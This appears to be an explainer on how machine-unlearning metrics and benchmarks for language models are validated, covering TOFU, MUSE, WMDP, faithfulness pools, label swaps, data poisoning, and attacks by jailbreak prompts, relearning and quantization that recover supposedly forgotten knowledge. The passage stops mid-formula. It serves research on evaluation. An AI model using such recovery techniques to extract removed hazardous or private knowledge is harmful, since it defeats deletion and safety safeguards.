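# Testing the tests of machine unlearning: how metrics of forgetting are validated and benchmarks kept hard

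## What does an unlearning metric measure, and why must it be tested?

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The target may be the influence of particular training examples, a body of knowledge, or the ability to produce a certain kind of content. Privacy law drove much of the field's early growth. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a broad right to have companies delete their personal data. Researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data too, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this reading as still under debate. Since the arrival of large language models, researchers have also proposed unlearning for copyrighted books in the training data and for knowledge that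 could help someone build a weapon.

An unlearning metric measures how much of the targeted knowledge remains in a model. Developers compute it after applying an unlearning method and treat a low value as evidence that the method worked. Whether the metric is reliable is a separate question, which researchers began to study systematically only after they had published dozens of metrics.

### The data and the models

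Two datasets define an unlearning task. The forget set contains the data or questions whose influence or content the developer wants to remove from the model, and the retain set contains those on which the model should perform as before.

Evaluating unlearning involves three models. The original model was trained on both the forget set and the retain set. The unlearned model is the original model after a developer has applied an unlearning method. One such method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set so that the correct answers become less probable. The retain model was trained without the forget set. It is the reference for true absence because the forget set cannot have shaped its parameters.

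Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, put the aim into a formula. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of the retain model, that is, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and let $p_u$ be that of the unlearned model. If $D$ is some measure of the distance between two distributions, and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of distributions that the unlearning method can reach, then the task is to find

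$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*).$$

The definition is awkward because its yardstick is the model that unlearning is meant to avoid training. Anyone able to retrain a large language model for every deletion request could simply deploy the result. Benchmarks get around this by using small amounts of data, on which training a retain model takes little compute.

### Three goals under one name

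The formula fits only one of the goals people call unlearning, which is removing the influence of data. Unlearning in this sense succeeds when nobody can tell the unlearned model from the retain model, which never trained on the forget set, so the right measure is a comparison between the two. Membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training data, is a test for this goal. A lower score is not always better. Unlearning has gone too far if the model behaves more strangely on the forget set than the retain model does, and that strangeness can itself reveal that the data was once there.

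Removing knowledge is different because a model can learn the same thing from many sources. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of him from the training data, retrain from scratch, and still have a model that can produce something that looks like him. Generative models generalise, and information about a concept is not confined to one part of the dataset. A retain model may therefore still have the knowledge, so a test of knowledge removal has to make a serious attempt to extract that knowledge from the model being tested, whatever its source.

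Suppressing a model's output is a weaker goal than removing what the model has learned. Filters suppress output, and so does training a model to decline certain questions. Ren and colleagues use the term "suppression-intended" for such methods, which restrict what the model outputs but accept that it may still encode the material. They note that complying with data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful content. The right measure of suppression is the model's output on the prompts that users are likely to send.

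Much of the trouble with unlearning metrics comes from using a measure of one goal as evidence for another. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", finds that recent work on language models most commonly treats a failure to reproduce the correct answer to questions about the forget set as a sign of success. This gives methods designed to block answers a built-in advantage, because a blocked answer counts as forgetting. The paper proposes judging results against a model retrained without the forget set. That comparison is right for testing whether the data's influence has been removed, but it is less conclusive for hazardous knowledge, because the retrained model may have learned the same knowledge from other data.

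### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence on unlearning metrics for language models comes from a few public benchmarks. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the most controlled of them. It contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors, which the language model GPT-4 generated from attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions. In a first attempt without these attributes, most of the fictitious authors were born in the 1970s and their book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers", patterns that a model might reproduce without having learned anything about these authors. An experimenter fine-tunes an already trained language model on the pairs, which means training it further on this smaller dataset, and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since none of these people exist, the fine-tuning is the only possible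 source of facts about them, and producing a retain model takes only one more fine-tuning run.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. Its News part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, split at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a retain set of 1.6 million, and a holdout set that the model never trains on. In the Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a collection of fan-wiki pages about it, so a method must remove the novels but keep knowledge of their fictional world. One test gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. In another, the model answers questions about the content.

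WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests a model for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write four-choice questions on the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that the benchmark would not publish that knowledge itself. They count 4,157 questions, while a later framework that includes the benchmark lists 3,668. A successful unlearning method lowers accuracy on these questions and leaves accuracy on tests of general knowledge unchanged.

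WMDP differs from the other two in that experimenters apply the unlearning method directly to a finished, publicly available model. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a 2026 paper on a new unlearning method, uses the benchmark's collection of relevant papers and documents as its forget set and Wikitext, a body of general text, as its retain set. Experimenters did not control what the model was trained on, and the benchmark supplies no retain model, so they measure forgetting by accuracy, where random guessing scores 25 percent. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that inference needs checking.

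### Scores computed from answers

In what follows, $x$ is a question, $y$ is its correct answer, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y^k$ is the $k$-th token, and $y^{<k}$ is all the answer tokens before it. A language model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step.

The simplest metric is answer probability. TOFU's version corrects for length:

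$$\text{Probability} = P(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the answer scores 0.9 with the correction for length but only 0.35 without it. Without the correction, long answers would look forgotten merely because they are long.

ROUGE compares texts. The model writes its own answer $f(x)$, and the ROUGE-L variant finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The recall version, which TOFU uses, is

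$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(f(x),\, y)}{|y|}, \quad \text{with lengths counted in words.}$$

Two further metrics come from research on memorisation, and Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, examined them for unlearning. Exact Memorization (EM) is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first when it has the correct preceding tokens in front of it:

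$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \mathbf{1}\{\text{top-ranked token after } [x, y^{<k}] \text{ is } y^k\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Extraction Strength (ES) depends on how much of the answer an examiner must supply before the model completes the rest without a mistake:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k_{\min}}{|y|}.$$

Here $k_{\min}$ is the smallest number of opening answer tokens after which the model, always choosing its top-ranked token, produces the remainder exactly. (Published versions of the formula are loose about whether the $k$-th token belongs to the part supplied or to the part produced; in the example below, it belongs to the part supplied.)

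Suppose we ask two imaginary models where the invented novelist Mira Solberg was born, and every word is one token. The table shows the correct answer and each model's top-ranked token at each position, given the correct preceding tokens.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Mira | Solberg | was | born | in | the | port | town | of | Tolvik |
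| Model A | Mira | Solberg | was | born | in | the | small | town | of | Bergen |
| Model B | Mira | Solberg | was | born | in | the | small | town | of | Tolvik |

Model A matches eight of the ten tokens, so its Exact Memorization is 0.8. It names the wrong town even when given the first nine tokens, so it needs all ten, and its Extraction Strength is $1 - 10/10 = 0$. Model B's Exact Memorization is 0.9. It needs the first seven tokens, up to and including "port", to finish correctly, so its Extraction Strength is $1 - 7/10 = 0.3$. Only Model B has the fact, but the Exact Memorization scores differ by just 0.1 because the metric gives "of" the same weight as "Tolvik". Extraction Strength separates the models more clearly, but it is strict. A model that named the right town early in a longer answer and then chose a different last word would also score 0.

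ROUGE does worse. When writing freely, Model A might answer "Mira Solberg was born in the small town of Bergen". Eight of the ten reference words appear in the right order, so its recall is 0.8, even though the birthplace, the one thing the question was about, is wrong. A model that replied only "Tolvik" would be right but would score 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher because it matches the template, the stock phrasing that can largely be guessed from the question.

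The effect is visible in real models. Maini and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 before any fine-tuning on TOFU, when neither model could have known anything about its fictitious authors. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.98 and 0.87. A ROUGE score of 0.4 on this benchmark can thus mean complete ignorance, and a score near zero is a sign that something other than forgetting has happened to the model.

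The Truth Ratio is an attempt to get away from exact wording. It compares a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\tilde{y}$, with false answers built on the same sentence pattern. In one of TOFU's examples the paraphrase gives an author's primary genre as historical fiction, and the false version has romance in the same place. In the original definition the false answers stand on top, with $\bar{P}_{\text{false}}$ as the average of their length-corrected probabilities:

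$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\bar{P}_{\text{false}}}{P(\tilde{y} \mid x)^{1/|\tilde{y}|}}.$$

A high value of $R_{\text{truth}}$ therefore means that little knowledge remains, the opposite of the other metrics. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a framework that brings the three benchmarks together, turned it round:

$$\text{Truth Ratio} = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{true}) + p(\text{false})}.$$

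Both terms again refer to answers of the same form, and 0.5 means that the model assigns them equal probability. If the true answer has a probability of 0.3 and the false one 0.1, the Truth Ratio is 0.75. If an unlearning method then makes both a hundred times less likely, answer probability falls to 0.003, which looks like forgetting, but the Truth Ratio stays at 0.75 because the true answer is still three times as likely as the false one.

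TOFU's Forget Quality metric compares the whole distribution of Truth Ratios from the unlearned model with that from the retain model. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, so a high value means the test found no significant difference. The comparison needs a retain model, which is rarely available outside TOFU.

### What a low score leaves open

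A model that scores close to zero on questions about the novelist Mira Solberg may lack the knowledge, as would a model never trained on text about her. Or its parameters may still encode her birthplace, but the model declines to answer or ranks another place just above the correct one. A third possibility is that the test asks the wrong questions. It may ask only where Solberg was born, when the model would name her if asked which novelist comes from Tolvik.

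Training can easily make a model stop expressing knowledge that it still has. Maini and colleagues tried a baseline method that trains the model to answer "I do not know" to questions from the forget set, and they ask how anyone could tell from such an answer whether the information is still there. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which many methods only suppressed the expression of knowledge and left the underlying representations open to attack. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a related failure, which it calls spurious unlearning, in which metrics fall almost to zero while the answers still contain the sensitive information in different words. The paper attributes this to a popular family of methods that lower the probability of the exact target answer and thereby raise the probability of similar phrasings with the same meaning.

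A test can miss knowledge that its questions don't draw out. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the questions could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. TOFU originally tested models on the same questions they had trained on, and Dorna and colleagues switched to paraphrased ones for a similar reason.

It is usually impossible to tell which of these cases applies to a deployed model, because nobody can simply look up a fact in its parameters. A retain model would help, but it costs too much to train, and the developer would first have to find every document that carries the fact among trillions of tokens of web text. That leaves no independent evidence to check the score against. Maini and colleagues also cite a proof by Thudi and colleagues that in certain scenarios unlearning cannot be audited even with a record of the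 whole training run.

Meta-evaluation instead tests the metrics on models whose contents are known because an experimenter put them there. Wang and colleagues had already compared several metrics by how well their scores before an attack predicted their scores after it, and Extraction Strength came out best. This shows that a metric is stable, but not that it tracks knowledge, since none of the comparisons used a model known to lack that knowledge. Dorna and colleagues added such models, assembled a public collection of more than 450 models, and set two requirements for the twelve metrics they tested. A metric is faithful if it gives consistently higher scores to models trained with the target knowledge than to models trained without it. It is robust if it still indicates forgetting after changes that teach the model nothing about the forget set, such as storing the weights at lower precision,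 and if further training on the forget set raises the unlearned model's score no faster than it would raise a retain model's score.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies the scheme to 20 metrics, including a new one based on a model's internal activations, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends it to 13 metrics for models that handle images as well as text. Dorna and colleagues present the two requirements as a minimum. A metric has to meet both, because one that returned the same number for every model would be robust but useless.

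## How are test models built whose contents are known?

An experimenter who controls what a model trains on has a record of what it could have learned. Some researchers train models with and without a set of invented facts and check whether a metric distinguishes the two groups. Others put a deliberate error into the forget set, apply an unlearning method, and look for traces of the error.

### The positive and negative pools

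Dorna and colleagues built their test of faithfulness on TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. The forget set covers 20 of them, and the retain set covers the other 180. Every test model starts as Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and trains on the retain set. The 30 models in the positive pool also learn the facts in the forget set. The 30 in the negative pool either train on other data as well or get no further training.

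Each pool comes in three variants. The table shows what each would contain about Mira Solberg, the invented novelist from the earlier example.

| Pool | Training data besides the retain set | What it contains about Solberg |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The original question-answer pairs | "Mira Solberg was born in the port town of Tolvik" |
| Positive | The same questions with reworded answers | "The novelist comes from Tolvik, a town with a harbour" |
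| Positive | Biographies of the 20 authors | Her life in running prose, with Tolvik mentioned along the way |
| Negative | None | Nothing |
| Negative | The same questions with wrong answers | "Mira Solberg was born in the small town of Bergen" |
| Negative | Biographies of celebrities | Nothing |

The positive variants test whether a metric can detect a fact regardless of the form in which a model learned it. A metric that responds only to exact training sentences would give high scores to models trained on the original pairs and low scores to models trained on the reworded answers. Models trained on the biographies are a harder test because they never saw the facts as answers to questions, so a metric that depends on training in that format would miss what they learned.

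The negative variants guard against false alarms. Training on wrong answers makes a model familiar with the questions, the authors' names and the stock phrasing of the replies, but not the facts. If such a model gets a high score, the metric is detecting that familiarity. Some negatives are trained on celebrity biographies because some positives are trained on author biographies. Otherwise, only positive models would have been trained on long biographical prose, and a metric could do well just by detecting that training. Other negatives are ordinary retain models, trained on the retain set alone.

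A larger language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the reworded and the wrong answers, and Google's Gemini turned each author's 20 question-answer pairs into a Wikipedia-style biography. TOFU already had paraphrases and false answers, but some metrics use those for scoring, so Dorna and colleagues generated new ones for training to ensure that no model would be scored on sentences it had memorised.

They also varied how heavily they trained the models. They trained each variant at five learning rates (the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters), from $1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and saved copies after 5 and 10 passes through the data. Three variants, five learning rates and two saved copies make 30 models per pool. The variation matters because heavy training on text like TOFU's can make all such text more probable, whether or not it is true. A metric that mainly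 reflects the amount of training would rank a heavily trained model from the negative pool above a lightly trained one from the positive pool.

Dorna and colleagues label the models by what they trained on, which is a weakness because a model doesn't learn everything in its training data. After five passes through a biography at the lowest learning rate, a model this small may have no usable trace of an author's birthplace. If a metric then gives the model a low score, that score is correct but counts as an error. A faithfulness score below 1 can therefore reflect errors in the labels as well as errors in the metric.

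### From scores to an AUC

To measure faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues compute the metric for all 60 models and ask how well the scores separate the pools. Their measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn model from the positive pool scores above a randomly drawn model from the negative pool. With $P$ and $N$ for the pools and $m$ for the metric,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{n \in N} \left( \mathbf{1}\{m(p) > m(n)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{m(p) = m(n)\} \right).$$

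The second term gives half a point for a tie.

Suppose three positive models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative models score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The AUC is the fraction of the nine positive-negative pairs in which the positive model scores higher. The models at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all three negatives, and the model at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The real test has 900 pairs because it compares every positive model with every negative one, including those trained at a different learning rate or for longer.

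The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all six numbers in the example would leave it at 0.89. This makes it possible to compare metrics that run on different scales, but it also means the AUC doesn't show what score counts as forgetting. Deciding that requires a threshold, and Dorna and colleagues choose the one that sorts the most pool models correctly.

In the example, a threshold of 0.55 sorts five of the six models correctly but misclassifies the positive model at 0.4 as lacking the knowledge. A threshold of 0.35 also sorts five correctly but misclassifies the negative model at 0.5 as still having the knowledge. Every threshold outside the gaps around these two values gets four or fewer right. Both mistakes lower accuracy equally, but a developer who has to prove a deletion would worry much more about the first. Dorna and colleagues later use the threshold to decide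 which unlearned models count as having forgotten when they test robustness.

### How the twelve metrics scored

Five of the twelve metrics are already familiar: answer probability, ROUGE, Exact Memorization, Extraction Strength and the Truth Ratio. Two more are versions of probability and ROUGE that use paraphrases. Jailbreak ROUGE applies ROUGE to answers given after a prompt designed to get past refusals. The other four are forms of membership inference. They measure how well a model's confidence separates examples in the forget set from newly generated examples of the same kind that no model has trained on, and they differ in how they compute confidence from token probabilities.

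| Metric | Faithfulness (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 |
| Membership inference, MinK | 0.93 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 |
| Probability | 0.82 |
| Membership inference, MinK++ | 0.81 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 |

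The Truth Ratio gets about 45 of the 900 pairs wrong, ROUGE about 190, and paraphrased probability about 260.

Paraphrased probability, which ranks last in the table, is the probability of a reworded correct answer. The Truth Ratio, which ranks first, adds only a comparison of that probability with the probability of a false answer.

Two imaginary models show why comparing the correct answer with a false one could matter so much. The first learned about Solberg from a biography but has had little practice at answering questions. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 and a false one 0.01. The second trained for a long time on wrong answers and gives a fairly high probability to any sentence in the right form, 0.10 for the correct answer and 0.12 for the false one. The second model seems to know more if we look only at the probability of the correct answer. The Truth Ratio, which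 divides that probability by the sum of the two, is 0.83 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

Most of the table fits this explanation, although Dorna and colleagues don't test it directly. Membership inference compares two sets of examples within one model, so a general rise in confidence affects both sets. Extraction Strength and Exact Memorization depend on which token ranks first, which doesn't change if all the good candidates rise or fall in probability together. Raw probability isn't corrected for such general shifts. ROUGE has a separate weakness, which is that it rewards stock phrasing.

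MinK++ is an exception, since it makes the same kind of comparison as the other membership metrics but reaches an AUC of only 0.81. Exact Memorization's 0.90 is also a little surprising, because the metric counts stock words as heavily as the fact itself. But if the stock phrasing adds about the same amount to every model's score, the order of the models stays the same, and the AUC doesn't change. The published AUCs pool all the variants, so they don't show which variants lower each metric's AUC.

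Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little with only 30 models in each pool. The results also come from one small model and one synthetic dataset, and Dorna and colleagues say their findings need extending to other set-ups. In their slides for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, they sum up the combined results for faithfulness and robustness as "no metric is truly faithful or robust".

### Swapped labels

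An image classifier can't be asked for a fact, but an experimenter can teach it a mistake as the known content and then check whether unlearning removes that mistake. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) call their version the interclass confusion test in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*.

The experimenter takes equal numbers of training images from two classes, say cats and dogs, swaps their labels, and trains the original model on the whole dataset. The experimenter then applies an unlearning method with the swapped images as the forget set, and counts how often the resulting model still mistakes cats for dogs or dogs for cats. A retain model trained without the swapped images provides the baseline, since even that model confuses some cats with dogs.

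Targeted error is the share of images from the two classes that the model assigns to the other class of the pair, so calling a cat a truck doesn't count. On a dataset with ten classes, a model that guesses at random has an ordinary error of 90 percent and a targeted error of 10 percent. Goel and colleagues measure targeted error on the images whose labels were swapped, to check whether the model has memorised those labels, and on images it wasn't trained on, to check whether the confusion has spread.

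At the time, many researchers judged unlearning by how close a model came to a retrained one in its weights or outputs. Goel and colleagues object that a network with random weights would fail this test even though it contains nothing from the forget set. They also argue that closeness guarantees little, proving that two simple networks can be arbitrarily close in weights and test error yet differ greatly in how easily small changes to an input cause errors and in how fairly they treat different groups. The proof concerns linear networks on a specially constructed data distribution, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

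In one study, researchers built models that had forgotten to different degrees to check whether their test was better than existing ones. They took a 110-layer network and retrained only the last 1, 10 or 50 layers without the forget set. These models fall between the original model and a fully retrained one. On a good test, scores should improve steadily from the original model to the fully retrained one, and no intermediate model should score the same as the fully retrained one.

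The usual tests were poor at telling the models apart. When the forget set was an entire class, a model with only its last layer retrained matched the fully retrained model's memorisation score, although its other 109 layers had trained on the forget set. When the forget set was a random sample of images, the scores barely distinguished 1 retrained layer from 10. The confusion test separated the models on both memorisation and spread. Goel and colleagues also tried assigning random wrong labels to randomly chosen images. This worked about as well for detecting memorised labels but had no detectable effect on unseen images, so the swap has to be systematic. Corrupting 1 percent of the dataset was enough to reveal leftover memorisation, and 5 percent to reveal leftover confusion on new images.

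Unlike the two pools, this scale includes models between full knowledge and none. It relies on the assumption that retraining more layers removes more of the forget set's influence, which is plausible but is not ground truth as a training record is.

A low targeted error can also come from a ruined model. In a separate experiment with five classes, Goel and colleagues removed one whole class and measured the share of its images that the model still assigned to it. Two published methods reduced this share from 98 percent to 22 and 21 percent. Random guessing would give 20 percent, with an overall test error of 80 percent. The two models' overall test errors were 74 and 80 percent, so the methods had also removed most of what the models had learned about the other four classes.

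In this test, a perfect unlearning method may have to leave the model better at the task than it was before. If half of all the cats and half of all the dogs carry swapped labels, the original model can't learn to tell the two apart, because the labels are as good as random. A model retrained on only the correctly labelled half can tell them apart. Goel and colleagues therefore expect methods that never use the retain set to fail. They regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for any method that claims to handle arbitrary deletions, and they leave open what score should count as a pass on real data.

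### Poisoned data as a marker

Data poisoning means tampering with a small part of a training set so that the model misbehaves. It is normally studied as a threat, but it can also be used to test unlearning, because the experimenter knows which examples are poisoned and what effect to look for. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poison a dataset, train a model on it and measure the effect. They then give an unlearning method the complete list of poisoned examples as its forget set and measure the effect again. If the method worked, the effect should match that measured in a model retrained without the poisoned examples.

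Four kinds of poison in the training data each leave their own trace in a test model. The first lowers the model's accuracy on everything. The second makes it misclassify one chosen image. The third changes its answer whenever a particular word appears in a text. The fourth is random noise, too faint to see, which has no significant effect on the model's performance and leaves only a statistical trace.

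That trace works as follows. Let $x$ be a clean training example, and let $\xi$ be the noise added to it, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. The experimenter keeps a record of $\xi$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, measured at the clean $x$, which is the direction in which a small change to the input would increase the loss fastest. The score for the example is

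$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert}.$$

If the model never trained on the noisy examples, $g$ is independent of $\xi$, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on them moves the mean away from 0, and complete unlearning should bring it back to 0.

In one experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues added noise to 750 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Noise not used in training gave a mean score of 0.013, while the noise used in training gave 0.346 (ignoring the sign). After unlearning by a method called noisy gradient descent, the latter score fell to 0.234, so about two thirds of the noise's effect remained. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of this size is useless for judging a single image. But averaging over 750 images reduces the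 random error to about 0.04, which is much smaller than 0.234. The test therefore needs only one training run, whereas the stronger kinds of membership inference need hundreds of additional models.

The full study tested eight unlearning methods, each allowed up to 10 percent of the computation used in the original training. The models were ResNet-18, which classifies images, and a 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, trained to judge film reviews. Between 1.5 and 2.5 percent of the training data was poisoned. No method removed every kind of poison.

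Two tests disagreed, which is the important result for the study of metrics. A standard membership inference test, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low, made most of the eight methods look successful. The noise test showed that none of them had fully removed the forget set's influence. Part of the reason is that the standard test detects few training examples when its false positive rate is limited to 1 percent.

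Whether a method appears to work also depends on which trace of the poisons one looks for. With 750 accuracy-lowering poisons, the classifier's test accuracy was 81.67 percent. Continuing to train it on the clean data raised this to 87.71 percent, close to the 89.24 percent of a retrained model. Yet in models given other poisons, the same treatment usually failed to remove the noise trace or the misclassification of a chosen image. Recovered accuracy is weak evidence of removal, since a model could regain it by learning more from good data even if the bad data still had some influence. Retraining only the last layers, which Goel and colleagues had found to be a strong baseline, lowered the classifier's accuracy to 49.90 percent.

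Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison is so hard to remove, both of which they checked on simpler linear and logistic models. First, poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more computation than the budget allows. Second, they move the parameters in a direction almost at right angles to the updates that clean data produces, so further training on clean data hardly reverses the change.

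If these explanations are right, they limit how far the results generalize. A method that fails to remove poison could still remove someone's ordinary photographs or medical notes quite well, because those changed the model less and in a less unusual direction. However, *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned and retrained models can remain distinguishable when tested on slightly altered inputs, even if all the training data is clean. So incomplete removal isn't limited to poison, although poison may exaggerate it.

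### How firm is the result on poisoning?

An earlier paper, *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), reported more success. It proposed a method called PGU and tested it on a classifier trained with deliberately wrong labels, which had lowered its accuracy from about 90 percent to as little as 45 percent. The paper reports that accuracy recovered significantly, even when half of the examples were mislabelled. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation framework, later tried PGU on a different network and found that it could not maintain test accuracy when the number of wrong labels to be removed rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Overall, *MUBox* found that success varies a great deal with the kind of poison and the setting, which is consistent with Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that some methods work on some poisons. The recovery reported in 2023 was in accuracy, which is weak evidence that other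 traces of the wrong labels were removed.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, consider a developer who has found only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining without those examples does not give a clean reference model, because the undiscovered ones poison the retrained model too. An experimenter who planted all the poison can avoid this, but an auditor who finds poison in a deployed system can't assume that a retrained model is free of it.

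### What pools and planted errors each leave out

Planted errors test how the forget set influences a model's behaviour in general. Swapping cat and dog labels in the forget set affects how the model classifies photographs outside it, so a method can't pass by blocking a fixed list of answers. *Position* values poisoning as a test because the behaviour it induces was never a memorised output. These experiments also use models that have been through unlearning. The pools contain no such models, and nobody trained any of the 60 to hide what it had learned. A metric could therefore separate the pools perfectly and still give a good score to an unlearning method that only suppresses answers.

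The pools are better suited than planted errors to testing metrics of factual knowledge. Extraction Strength and ROUGE compare a model's output with a correct text answer, and a classifier that confuses cats with dogs doesn't provide one. The pools also include models trained on misleading material, such as wrong answers about the right authors, which can show that a metric is reacting to familiarity rather than knowledge. Planted errors offer no comparable check on text metrics. Invented biographies are also much closer than poisoned images to the personal information that people ask companies to delete.

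If a planted error remains after unlearning, that is strong evidence that the method failed, provided the retain model doesn't show the same error. The error's absence is weaker evidence that the method worked, because a method that undoes one planted error may leave another. For example, continued training on clean data repaired most of the lost accuracy in one set of models but usually left the noise trace in another. A high AUC on the pools is similarly limited, because it covers only the kinds of difference that Dorna and colleagues built into their 60 models.

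## Does a verdict of forgetting survive changes to the model?

Unlike the models in the pools, an unlearned model comes with no record of what it still contains, so researchers test a verdict of forgetting indirectly. They change the model, recompute the metric, and check whether the score changes as it would if the knowledge were gone.

### Scores before and after an attack

Wang and colleagues justify this kind of test with a causal graph. Knowledge stored in the parameters, $K$, affects both the value of the metric, $M$, and the model's behaviour, $B$. An intervention, $I$, also affects behaviour, but only through what they call superficial behaviours, $S$, without touching the knowledge:

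$$K \to M, \qquad K \to B, \qquad I \to S \to B.$$

Suppose an unlearned model refuses to say where Mira Solberg was born, but gives the answer when the prompt is reworded. Rewording the prompt doesn't change the parameters, so if a metric jumps when the examiner switches prompts, its earlier low value reflected the refusal and not a lack of knowledge. Nobody can observe the model's knowledge $K$ directly, so Wang and colleagues judge a metric by how little its value changes under interventions.

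They ask that the scores before and after an intervention lie close to a straight line, not that they stay the same. They measure this with the Pearson correlation coefficient (1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation). Each comparison pools results from two language models, three sizes of forget set and four unlearning methods, so that the quirks of one method don't determine the result. Besides ROUGE, Exact Memorization and Extraction Strength, they tested perplexity, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the unlearned model's predictions have moved from the original model's.

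The first of four interventions was a set of prompts designed to get past refusals. The second was probing, which reads predictions out of a model's middle layers instead of its last one. The third was relearning the forget set for one pass through the data, and the fourth was replacing 5 percent of the tokens in the reference answers with random ones.

Relearning disturbed the metrics most. Extraction Strength held up best under relearning and probing, while ROUGE was the least robust under relearning, the prompts and the random tokens. Under probing, perplexity on data outside the forget set correlated negatively with its earlier values. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend Extraction Strength.

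Some of the interventions don't fit the causal graph, which weakens the evidence. Wang and colleagues point out in their appendix that an intervention should leave the stored knowledge unchanged. Relearning changes it, so they say the prompts and probing deserve more weight. But they trained their probe, a small added model, on all of TOFU, apparently including the forget set, so the probe itself may have supplied some of the answers. The prompts are the only intervention that clearly adds no knowledge, and under them Extraction Strength, Exact Memorization and perplexity performed about equally.

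Correlation is also a lenient standard. If three unlearned models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before an intervention and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after it, the correlation is 1, even though all three models turned out to have much more knowledge than the metric first indicated. Wang and colleagues accept this because they want to compare unlearning methods, and the order of the three models hasn't changed. A stable order isn't enough for a developer who has to say whether one particular model has forgotten something.

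### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization comes closer to the ideal of an intervention that teaches the model nothing. It stores each weight in fewer bits, and developers routinely use it to run large models on cheaper hardware. The simplest form just rounds every weight and uses no data.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied quantization to unlearned models on the MUSE benchmark. It tested two families of unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (which treats the forget-set answers as examples of what not to say), both alone and with two kinds of added constraint that protect performance on the retain set. With these constraints, the unlearned models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. One model made to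 unlearn the Harry Potter novels went from 13 percent to about 89 percent.

The explanation that Zhang and colleagues give is simple arithmetic. A common way to quantize a block of weights $w$ to $N$ bits is to round each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$\hat{w} = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

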